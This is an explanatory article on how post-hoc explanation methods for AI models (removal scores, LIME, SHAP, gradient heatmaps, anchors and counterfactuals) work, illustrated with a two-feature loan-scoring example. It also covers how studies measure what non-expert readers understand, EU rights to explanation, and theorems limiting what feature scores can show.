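# How well post-hoc explanations of AI systems work for non-expert users

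## What post-hoc explanations are for, who reads them and how success is measured

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained AI model's output that a separate procedure, or the model itself, produces afterwards. Developers use these explanations because many current models compute their outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers, which nobody can read through and follow. An explanation may be a list of influential features, a heatmap over an image (a saliency map), a simple model that imitates the complex one, or a few sentences from a chatbot about its own answer. Two of the best-known procedures, LIME and SHAP, score the features behind a single output. The field that develops and tests these methods is called explainable AI.

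Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a model of this kind, and the model's output for one application is a refusal. The applicant receives a bar chart of feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to the output. The longest bar, labelled "debt relative to income", points towards refusal. A shorter bar for the few months he has spent in his current job points the same way, and a third, for a savings account he has held for years, points towards approval. He wants to know whether the bank has his figures right and what he could change before he applies again. The engineer who maintains the model looks at the same chart to find out whether the model gives weight to something it should ignore, which would matter for thousands of other applicants. The chart gives each of them part of an answer, but it doesn't show how far his debt would have to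 fall to reverse the refusal, or how often the model misjudges people in his position.

Some models need no separate explanation. The bank could instead use a scorecard that adds points for income, subtracts points for debt and approves everyone above a cutoff. Anyone who can do basic arithmetic could follow a decision from start to finish. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls a model "interpretable" when its design is based on experts' understanding of the domain, and uses "explainable" for an opaque model that is explained afterward. Much of the literature uses the two words interchangeably.

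People may not understand a model even if it is designed to be readable. A scorecard with four hundred lines, for example, is readable only in principle. A post-hoc explanation is also separate from the model, so it can misrepresent how the model works. Researchers call the accuracy of the match faithfulness. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) treats usefulness to people and accuracy about the model as separate requirements, and an explanation can meet either one without the other. The applicant's chart might be clear but name the wrong reasons, or it might be accurate but not help him understand the decision.

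### The readers and what they need

Many automated systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code, run without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that such systems do not need them, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has given people enough reason to rely on the system. Explanations are needed, they argue, when people cannot fully specify what they want from a system. A bank may want its model to be fair, for example, but fairness may be too abstract to encode completely, and the designers may have overlooked a bias they would otherwise have ruled out. Accuracy figures will not reveal a failure on a criterion that nobody specified, but an explanation might, if its reader can recognise the failure.

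What an explanation needs to do depends largely on who reads it. A lay user, such as the loan applicant, has no training in machine learning and no professional expertise in the task. The applicant needs an explanation that helps him correct a wrong entry, contest the decision, or change his circumstances. A domain professional, such as the bank's loan officer, a clinician or a fraud analyst, knows the task but not the technology. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation on a particular application. Engineers, who here include data scientists, build, test or maintain models and read explanations to find faults.

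These purposes call for different information. Doshi-Velez and Kim separate local questions, such as why a model rejected a particular loan application, from global questions about the patterns a model follows in general. An engineer looking for bias has a global question, and must piece together an answer from many local explanations or find another tool. Readers also differ in how much time they have. A doctor at a bedside has to take in an explanation quickly, whereas someone investigating discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim offered these differences as hypotheses to test in experiments.

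European Union law supports lay readers who need an explanation to contest a decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation (case C-203/22). According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The judges added that it could be appropriate to state how far different personal data would have changed the result, which the applicant's bar chart does not show. If a firm claims that the material contains trade secrets, it must give it to the supervisory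 authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. The EU's AI Act adds a separate right. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, from the organisation that used the system. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based on most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, a list that includes credit scoring. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Until those rules apply, the article has no practical effect because no system yet counts as high-risk, as the Commission explained in slides included in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII*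 (2025). Systems already on the market when those rules take effect will mostly stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### What a reader should come away with

"Understand" is a vague word, so researchers often refer instead to a mental model, a person's working picture of what an AI system does. With an accurate mental model of the AI's capability, the loan officer would know what information the system uses (debt and job tenure, say, but not the applicant's postcode). She would also know when it tends to be right, perhaps for salaried applicants with long credit records, and when it fails, perhaps for the self-employed, whose income arrives unevenly. She could then follow the system on one file and overrule it on the next for good reason.

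A chart explaining one decision directly addresses only the first part, and only for that case. A list of influential features can't show whether the model is right, because that depends on what happens afterwards. A reader can still sometimes infer a failure from an explanation. If the longest bar were for the colour of ink on the application form, any loan officer would suspect a spurious cue, a feature that happened to go with good or bad repayment in the training data but has no real connection with it. Her inference depends on her knowledge of lending as much as on the chart. It also depends on the fault looking strange, and a model can err for reasons that look sensible.

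Experimenters have several ways of checking what a reader has learned.

| Measure | What the researcher records | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | The person's prediction of the model's output on a new input | "Will the model approve this next applicant?" |
| Counterfactual simulation | The person's prediction of the output after a given change to the input | "Will it still refuse him if he halves his debt?" |
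| Error detection | Whether the person spots wrong outputs or finds a fault in the model | An engineer notices that the model relies on postcodes |
| Decision accuracy | The share of the person's own final decisions that are correct | How often the loan officer, with the model's advice, judges borrowers correctly |
| Over-reliance | How often the person follows the AI's advice when it is wrong | The officer turns down a sound borrower because the model did |
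| Self-report | The person's own rating of understanding, trust or satisfaction | "I understand why the model refused this application", from 1 to 7 |

In forward simulation, the model's output counts as the correct answer even when the model is wrong about the borrower, because the test measures knowledge of the model. The experiment needs a comparison group that sees the same cases without explanations, because a person can score well without learning anything from them. If the model approves 80 of every 100 applicants, someone who always answers "approve" scores 80 per cent. Counterfactual simulation is closer to the applicant's own problem. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version, the participant sees an input and an output and must work out what change to the input would produce a different, desired output. This is harder than predicting the effect of a change someone else has chosen,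 but it is what a refused applicant has to do.

Decision accuracy, which seems to be the most important measure for professionals, can rise even when they don't understand the model. Suppose a model is right on 85 of 100 loan applications and a loan officer, working alone, is right on 70. If she copies the model, her accuracy rises by 15 points to 85 per cent, and she repeats all 15 of its errors. If she knew where the model fails, she might catch five of those errors and wrongly overrule two good recommendations, which would bring her to 88 per cent. Her understanding would have added three points, on top of the 15 she gained from having a good model. Careful studies therefore compare people who see advice with an explanation against people who see the same advice without one, and they separately report over-reliance, or how often people follow wrong advice. Over-reliance also has to be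 reported alongside a second figure, because an officer who did the opposite of every recommendation would never follow a wrong one but would decide 85 of the 100 cases wrongly.

Self-reports are easy to collect and suit some questions, such as whether staff would willingly use a tool, but they cannot replace the other measures. People who rate an explanation usually can't see the model's inner workings, so they can't tell a faithful chart from a tidy but false one and may rate both equally highly. Higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. A loan officer who trusts a failing model more after reading its explanations is worse off, but a trust questionnaire would count this as a success. Experts' self-reports can be unreliable too. Suh and colleagues cite earlier research in which domain experts were vastly overconfident about their understanding of explanation methods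 they had helped to design. Later experiments compared how well people felt they understood explanations with how well the same people did when tested.

### Three levels of testing, and how rarely people take part

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use, and most later surveys have adopted their scheme. At the most demanding level, called application-grounded evaluation, real users do real tasks. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and researchers measure the errors found, the new facts learned and any reduction in discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a human would have helped the same people. Such studies take time, money and willing experts. They are rare in language-processing research, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability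 for Neural NLP*.

At the human-grounded level, people still take part, but they do a simplified task that keeps the essential features of the real one. Lay participants can stand in for experts, which makes large samples affordable. Forward and counterfactual simulation are tests of this kind. In another, participants choose the better of two explanations, but this measures preference and has the same weakness as other ratings.

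Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher picks a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions, and computes it. This suits immature methods and cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the proxy most appropriate once studies with people have shown that explanations or models of that type help. For example, shortness is worth optimising if experiments have established that readers do better with short explanations. Without that evidence, a better score shows only that the explanation got shorter. Measures of faithfulness are a partial exception, because they can establish without participants that an explanation is wrong about the model. They still cannot establish that anyone learns from a correct explanation.

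Few papers on explainable AI test explanations on people. Suh and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested testing on people, and three reviewers excluded 16 of these as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 included some kind of human evaluation, or 0.7 per cent of all the papers found.

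That figure is almost certainly too low. The search looked for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback" but not "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment, so it missed papers whose abstracts used only that term. The 18,254 papers also include any that mention the field by name, even if they don't propose an explanation method. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7 per cent. An earlier survey they cite, by Nauta and colleagues, found a still higher share. Of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five had evaluated with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. For papers at prominent venues, one in five is probably the better estimate. By either count, most papers don't test explanations with users.

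The studies involving people were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many took part, and a number relied on two or three domain experts. Many recruited college students to judge tools meant for doctors, pilots or security analysts. Many only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, yes or no, or had them compare the new method with a plainly worse alternative that had grammatical errors or flawed logic. Some of these studies therefore recorded only participants' opinions.

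## How the main methods work and what their output says

A loan model with two inputs is enough to show how the main methods work and why their results differ. The inputs are whether an applicant has a high income and whether they have a clean payment record. The model outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.5.

| | Poor payment record | Clean payment record |
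|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| High income | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Ana has a high income and a clean payment record, and she scores 0.9. Ben has a high income but a poor payment record, so he scores 0.4 and the bank refuses him. Compared with an applicant who has neither advantage, a high income alone adds 0.2 and a clean record alone adds 0.1. Having both adds 0.7, which is the sum of those two effects plus a joint bonus of 0.4 that appears only when both are present.

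With 50 yes-or-no inputs instead of two, the table would have more than a quadrillion cells. Feature attribution methods therefore reduce the model's behaviour to one number per feature, and they have to include the joint bonus in one or more of those numbers.

### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest method replaces one feature with a neutral or unfavourable value, runs the model again and records the drop in its output. Replacing Ana's high income with an ordinary one lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3, a drop of 0.6. Replacing her clean record with a poor one lowers it from 0.9 to 0.4, a drop of 0.5. The two drops add up to 1.1, but Ana's output is only 0.7 higher than that of an applicant with neither advantage. The method counts the joint bonus twice because replacing either feature removes all of it.

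Each score measures how far the output would fall if one value changed and everything else stayed the same. An engineer who sees a large drop can conclude that the model depends on that feature for this applicant, but a drop of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. If the bank stored both monthly and annual salary, and either figure were enough for the model, removing one would change nothing and both would score zero. Ana may misread the 0.60 as a forecast of what would happen if she lost her well-paid job. But she might then start missing payments too, and the output would fall to 0.2 instead of 0.3.

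Researchers do the same with images by covering part of the picture, which is called occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded, at each position, the probability that an image-recognition network gave to the correct label. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". An engineer can infer from this that the network was responding to the dog and not merely to its surroundings. However, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that altering pixels can make an image unnatural, so the score may drop simply because the training data contained nothing like it.

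### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

LIME tests many altered copies of an input at once and summarises the results with a small linear model, which is a weighted sum of features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by rewriting the input as a row of switches that a person can understand. For a text, each switch stands for a word that is present or absent. For an image, it stands for a patch of similar pixels that the software leaves alone or turns grey. The software then makes copies with random switches turned off, runs the original model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Finally it selects a limited number of features and chooses their weights to make this total as small as possible:

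Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the original model's output on copy z, g(z) is the linear surrogate's output on the same copy, and π(z) is the closeness weight. Ribeiro and colleagues set π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The number σ controls how quickly the weight decreases with distance, and someone has to choose it.

Ana's case has only four possible copies. Suppose the closeness weights are 1 for the copy with both advantages, 0.5 for each copy with one, and 0.1 for the copy with neither. The surrogate is a starting value b, plus an amount h if income is high, plus an amount c if the record is clean. Minimising the weighted error gives three equations:

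2.1b + 1.5h + 1.5c = 1.27

1.5b + 1.5h + 1.0c = 1.10

1.5b + 1.0h + 1.5c = 1.05

The solution is h = 0.52, c = 0.42 and b ≈ −0.07. The surrogate gives Ana a score of 0.87, close to her actual 0.90. It gives the applicant with neither advantage an impossible score of −0.07 instead of 0.20, because that distant case had so little weight in the fit.

LIME's output shows which few features, added together with fixed weights, best reproduce the model's outputs on altered copies close to the input. This can be very useful to an engineer. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94 per cent of held-out messages. LIME's list for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message header unrelated to either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages,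 and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. An engineer can rightly conclude that the classifier relies on a spurious cue and that its accuracy figure is misleading.

The engineer also needs to know how well the surrogate fits. A linear surrogate may fit poorly if the original model is highly nonlinear even among nearby cases, but the software can measure the mismatch on the copies and report it. Other failures come from the switches. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches can't explain that behaviour, since the tint covers the whole picture.

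A high income adds only 0.2 for anyone with a poor record, but a lay reader may take Ana's 0.52 as its general value. A positive weight shows only that the model's output rises with a feature, but readers can easily take it to mean that the feature causes the outcome. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a model in which "sneeze" and "headache" count towards a flu prediction. Readers know that sneezing doesn't cause flu, but if the same list named an unfamiliar blood protein, a patient might well conclude that lowering the protein would lower the risk of disease.

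### SHAP: averaging over every order

SHAP uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this person and a reference output. The rule adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

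| Order | Change when high income is added | Change when clean record is added |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Record first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The general formula for the score of feature i, among M features, is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum covers every set S of features that doesn't contain i. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, so the final bracket is the change in output from adding i. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In Ana's case, this fraction is always one half.

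Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and justified it by three axioms. *Local accuracy* means that the feature scores, added to the reference applicant's result, equal Ana's result (0.2 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.9). *Missingness* means that a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero. *Consistency* means that if the bank revised the model so that a high income made at least as much difference as before in every combination of features, the score for income could not go down.

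Lundberg and Lee stated that only Shapley values have all three properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a counterexample, which also applies to Ana. Always adding income first gives scores of 0.20 for income and 0.50 for the record. These scores have all three properties, but they depend on an arbitrary order. The missing property is *symmetry*, which requires equal scores for two features that make equal contributions in every combination. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restores a version of symmetry and proves that only one set of scores then has all the properties.

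Thirty features have over a billion combinations, so practical software takes shortcuts. TreeSHAP exploits the structure of models built from decision trees. KernelSHAP works with any model and turns the calculation into a weighted linear fit, much like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make such a fit produce Shapley values:

π(S) = (M − 1) / ( (M choose |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) )

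The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, which forces the surrogate to match those two cases exactly. For Ana, this fixes the starting value at 0.2 and makes the two scores add up to 0.7. The scores that best fit the two cases in between are 0.40 and 0.30.

A Shapley value is the average amount by which a feature moves the output away from the reference when it joins the others, taken over all the orders in which it could join. The values add up exactly to the gap between one output and the reference, so an engineer gets a complete account of that gap. But an average doesn't give the effect of any particular change. Ana might subtract the 0.30 for her payment record from her score of 0.9 and conclude that she would still have been approved at 0.6 with a poor record. In fact she would have scored 0.4, like Ben, and the bank would have refused her.

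### Why three sound procedures give three answers

The three procedures gave different answers because they split the 0.4 joint bonus differently between income and the record, on top of the 0.2 that income adds alone and the 0.1 that the record adds alone. None involved an arithmetic error or a misreading of the model.

| Procedure | High income | Clean record | Portion of the joint bonus given to each feature |
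|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 0.60 | 0.50 | all of it (0.40) |
| Linear surrogate with the weights above | 0.52 | 0.42 | four-fifths (0.32) |
| Shapley values | 0.40 | 0.30 | half (0.20) |

Where the surrogate's results fall between those of removal and Shapley depends on its closeness weights. If the applicant with neither advantage had a weight of zero, the surrogate would give 0.60 and 0.50, the same as removal. If all four cases counted equally, it would give 0.40 and 0.30, the same as Shapley. If the model had no joint bonus, so that Ana scored 0.5, all three procedures would give 0.20 and 0.10.

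Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, follow this pattern and differ in three choices: how to remove a feature, which of the model's outputs to examine, and how to summarise the effects. So far only the summary has varied in Ana's case, but changing the output also changes the features' scores. Suppose the bank wants to explain the decision instead of the score, and counts approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Only an applicant with both advantages gets a 1, so income and the record each have a Shapley value of 0.50, and income no longer looks more important. Kumar and Chandran (2021) showed in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that even the most important feature can differ between explanations of the same model, depending on whether they explain a probability, its log odds or the final decision.

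### What counts as an absent feature

Most models need a value for every input, so software can't leave Ana's income out and has to replace it with something. In the calculations above, "absent" meant the unfavourable value, but other definitions are just as defensible. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) calls Shapley values the de facto standard for data in tables and lists seven definitions of absence for them.

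The choice matters most when features go together. Suppose that half of the bank's customers have both advantages and the other half have neither. The average score across customers is then 0.55. Here are Ana's Shapley values under three common definitions:

| What replaces an absent feature | Reference score | High income | Clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed baseline (ordinary income, poor record) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
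| The value of a customer picked at random | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The value of a random customer who matches Ana on the features that are present | 0.55 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

When the replacement values come from random customers, half of them are as good as Ana's own, so her advantages seem smaller. The software also has to run the model on people with a high income and a poor record, and these outputs affect the explanation even though this bank has no such customers. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that a model has learned little about such combinations, so its outputs for them may have no bearing on a real applicant.

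The conditional approach avoids the impossible combinations by picking only customers who match Ana. Among these customers, everybody with a high income also has a clean record, so either fact alone is enough to expect a score of 0.9. The two features therefore share the credit equally, even though the model responds more strongly to income.

The conditional approach can also assign importance to a feature that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a simple linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten available features, but all seven received non-zero scores because they were statistically related to the other three. An engineer checking for discrimination could wrongly conclude that such a model uses a patient's sex. Kumar and colleagues note that some researchers see this as an advantage, since a model can discriminate through a stand-in,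 such as a postcode that indicates race, and conditional scores can reveal this. Both views seem reasonable. The first concerns whether the model's calculation uses a feature, and the second concerns whether the feature carries information that the calculation uses.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional approach. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the probabilities this approach requires are typically unknown and have to be estimated. According to Covert and colleagues, KernelSHAP's default setting instead draws the replacement values without regard to the features that are present. Two charts labeled "SHAP" may therefore use different definitions.

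If the baseline is an applicant with neither advantage, the chart explaining Ben's refusal shows +0.20 for income and 0 for his payment record, since his record is the same as the baseline applicant's. He could easily conclude that his record played no part, although a clean one would raise his score from 0.4 to 0.9. If the baseline is a successful applicant like Ana, the chart shows 0 for income and −0.50 for the record, which is far more useful to him. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend something similar for refused borrowers. They suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on features such as age, so that the chart attributes the refusal only to things the applicant can change. Ben can't interpret either chart unless he knows which baseline the bank chose.

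### Heatmaps for images

Removing pixels one by one would be slow, so many image methods use slopes (gradients) instead. A slope measures how fast the output would change if an input changed very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They calculated the slope of one class's score for every pixel, which needs only a single backward pass through the network. They then dropped the plus and minus signs, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and displayed the result as a saliency map. A tiny change to a bright pixel would affect the score a lot. Because the signs are gone, the map doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

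Ana's case can be adapted by letting income (a) and payment record (r) vary smoothly between 0 and 1:

score = 0.2 + 0.2a + 0.1r + 0.4ar

At Ana's position, where both inputs equal 1, the slope is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.60 for income and 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.50 for the record. These match the removal scores only because this formula is a straight line in each input. Slopes can mislead when an effect levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its single input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the slope is zero, so a gradient map would show the input as having no importance even though it produced the entire output.

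Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline such as an all-black image and moves in a straight line to the real one, collecting slopes along the way. The score for input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. On the way from (0, 0) to Ana's (1, 1), the slope for income rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 and averages 0.40, while the slope for the record rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and averages 0.30. The scores again add up to the 0.7 difference. They equal the Shapley values here, but that isn't a general rule. When a model's output is the smaller of two inputs, say 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives all the credit to the 1, whereas the Shapley rule splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results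 "somewhat subjective".

An engineer can use Integrated Gradients to divide the difference between the real image's score and the baseline's among the pixels. The result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, any black pixel gets a share of exactly zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the network recognises an object by its black parts. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not address interactions between features or the logic the network follows.

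Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, works deeper inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network, which still keeps track of where things are, produces a stack of small grids. Each grid records where in the picture the network has detected some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the slopes of the class score over each grid to find out how much that grid matters, multiplies every grid by its average, adds them together and sets negative values to zero:

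wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ)

Here y is the class score, Aₖ is grid number k and Z is the number of cells in it. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, and the software stretches it over the photograph. The map marks the areas where detected patterns raised the score, but it does not show evidence against the class.

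One of Selvaraju and colleagues' photographs shows a cat and a dog. For the class "tiger cat", the heatmap covers only the cat, so an engineer can tell that the network didn't confuse the two animals. But the researchers point out that the map doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. It might have responded to the stripes, the ears or the texture of the fur. A lay reader who sees the cat lit up will probably assume that the network recognised it as a person would. The same problem arises with medical scans, where a heatmap may highlight a lung whether the network detected a tumour or a tube left by an earlier treatment. Heatmaps are therefore better for finding faults than for ruling them out. A bright area on a caption in the corner of the image shows that something is wrong, but a bright area in the right place doesn't establish that the network used it for the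 right reason.

### Rules, examples and counterfactuals

Some methods explain an output without scores. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses a rule that is nearly always sufficient to produce the output. For Ana the rule would be "if income is high and the payment record is clean, the model approves". The software tests candidate rules on altered copies of the input. "Income is high" alone would fail as a rule, because the model refuses every copy with a poor payment record. Two figures describe a rule's quality. Precision is how often the model gives the stated output when the rule applies, and coverage is how many cases the rule applies to. An engineer can use a precise rule, unlike a list of scores, to predict the model's behaviour on every case the rule covers. Lay readers may assume that anyone who doesn't meet the rule will be refused, but a different model could fit the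 same rule and also approve homeowners who don't meet it. According to the Alan Turing Institute, the software has to divide continuous quantities such as income into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and it may find no suitable rule when the model is complex or the required precision is very high.

Example-based explanations show the user other cases. The software may find past applicants whose data most resemble Ben's, or estimate which training cases would have changed his score most if the developers had left them out. The second approach can help an engineer find wrongly labelled records. Ben might think the bank compared him with the people on the list and copied their outcomes, when in fact the software picked them afterwards, using a measure of similarity that a developer chose.

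A counterfactual explanation comes closest to what a refused applicant wants to know. It names a change to some of the inputs that would have changed the output if all the others had stayed the same, and ideally the change is as small as possible. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refused you a loan because your income was £30,000 and would have offered it if your income had been £45,000. For Ben, that change is a clean payment record, which would raise his score from 0.4 to 0.9. An applicant with neither advantage would need to change both features, because improving only one would leave the score below 0.5.

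Often, several changes would reverse the decision, and the smallest isn't necessarily the most practical. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering a varied set that takes into account what the person can change. An engineer can also use counterfactuals to look for direct discrimination. If changing only an applicant's sex reverses the decision, the model depends on sex. Even if the decision stays the same, the model may discriminate through a feature correlated with sex.

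Counterfactuals describe the model, not the world. Wachter and colleagues compare them to statements about what a person believes, using the example of someone who trusts Capricorns more than other people. If you are a Capricorn, that person would trust you less if you had a different star sign, but this reveals nothing about whether you are trustworthy. A counterfactual also doesn't guarantee that Ben's next application will succeed. He may need years to build up a clean payment record, and by the time he applies again, his income could have changed and the bank may have replaced the model.

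## What can be proved about feature scores

Suppose a second bank scores applicants on the same two facts, income and payment record, and also approves anyone who reaches 0.5. Its model's scores match the first bank's for applicants with both advantages or neither, but it gives higher scores to those with only one.

| Applicant | First bank | Rival bank |
|---|---|---|
| Neither advantage | 0.2, refused | 0.2, refused |
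| Clean record only | 0.3, refused | 0.5, approved |
| High income only | 0.4, refused | 0.6, approved |
| Both advantages | 0.9, approved | 0.9, approved |

Ana scores 0.9 at both banks. The rival's model has no joint bonus, so a high income always adds 0.4 and a clean record always adds 0.3. Her Shapley values are 0.40 and 0.30, the same as at the first bank. The two charts are identical, but if she began to miss payments, the first bank would refuse her and the rival would still approve her. So nobody can tell from the chart alone what would happen if one feature changed, however well they understand Shapley values.

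Even the sign of a feature score can mislead. A third bank might give 1.0 to applicants with only a high income and 0.9 to applicants with only a clean record. Ana's chart would again show 0.40 and 0.30, even though her clean record lowers this bank's score for her from 1.0 to 0.9. Engineers read explanations partly to catch such perverse models, but this chart would not show the fault.

The chart does rule some models out. At all three banks, an applicant with only a high income scores 0.1 more than one with only a clean record, and the same is true of any other model that produces this chart and the same top and bottom scores. But the chart doesn't determine what either of these two applicants scores, and the number of undetermined outputs grows quickly with the number of features. A model with ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible outputs. If a reader knows two of them, the person's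 own and the reference, the ten Shapley values provide only nine independent equations for the other 1,022, because the values must add up to a known total.

### Why any score can go with any behaviour

Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single input x, which follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The model is

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

When a model has only one feature, that feature's Shapley value is the person's output minus the average output. If a person with x = 1 scores 2 and the average score is 0, the Shapley value of x is +2. Her score is already at the model's peak, so any change in x would lower it, but she may conclude from the +2 that raising x further would help. The average depends mostly on people unlike her, so the Shapley value doesn't show how her score would change if x changed slightly.

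*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that every method with two properties has this weakness. *Completeness*, called local accuracy in SHAP, means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline average. *Linearity* means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

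The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the person's value and that some baseline cases lie outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the family of possible models includes functions made of straight pieces joined end to end, which neural networks of ordinary size can represent. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the person and any score, some model in the family has both. The proof uses a model that depends only on the feature in question, as in the one-feature case. Its output near the person stays as required, while further away the line bends up or down until the average produces the chosen score.

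So a model in which a higher income helps an applicant and a model in which it hurts can give income the same score. Any rule for reading the chart must then give the same answer for both, which leads to this limit:

guaranteed success rate on "helps" models + guaranteed success rate on "hurts" models ≤ 1

If a rule correctly identifies every "helps" model at least 80 per cent of the time, its guaranteed accuracy on "hurts" models is at most 20 per cent. Someone who ignored the chart and said "helps" eight times out of ten would do equally well. The same limit applies to judging whether the output responds to a feature at all, as an engineer might want to do for a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials that drew this kind of conclusion from scores, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival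 results.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for every model in a rich family, but ordinary training may never produce the models for which the scores fail. Bilodeau and colleagues addressed this possibility in two ways. They proved that, under their assumptions, for a curve drawn at random from a very simple one-feature family, the sign of the score disagrees with the true direction between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, which included credit approvals, wine and small photographs. For 20 test cases per dataset, they compared what the scores suggested with what happened when they changed a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables of data, but every method was close to chance on images. Because the networks came from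 ordinary training, these experiments are better evidence than the theorem that the scores can fail in practice. They don't show that SHAP fails at every task, since both questions tested concerned small changes to one feature.

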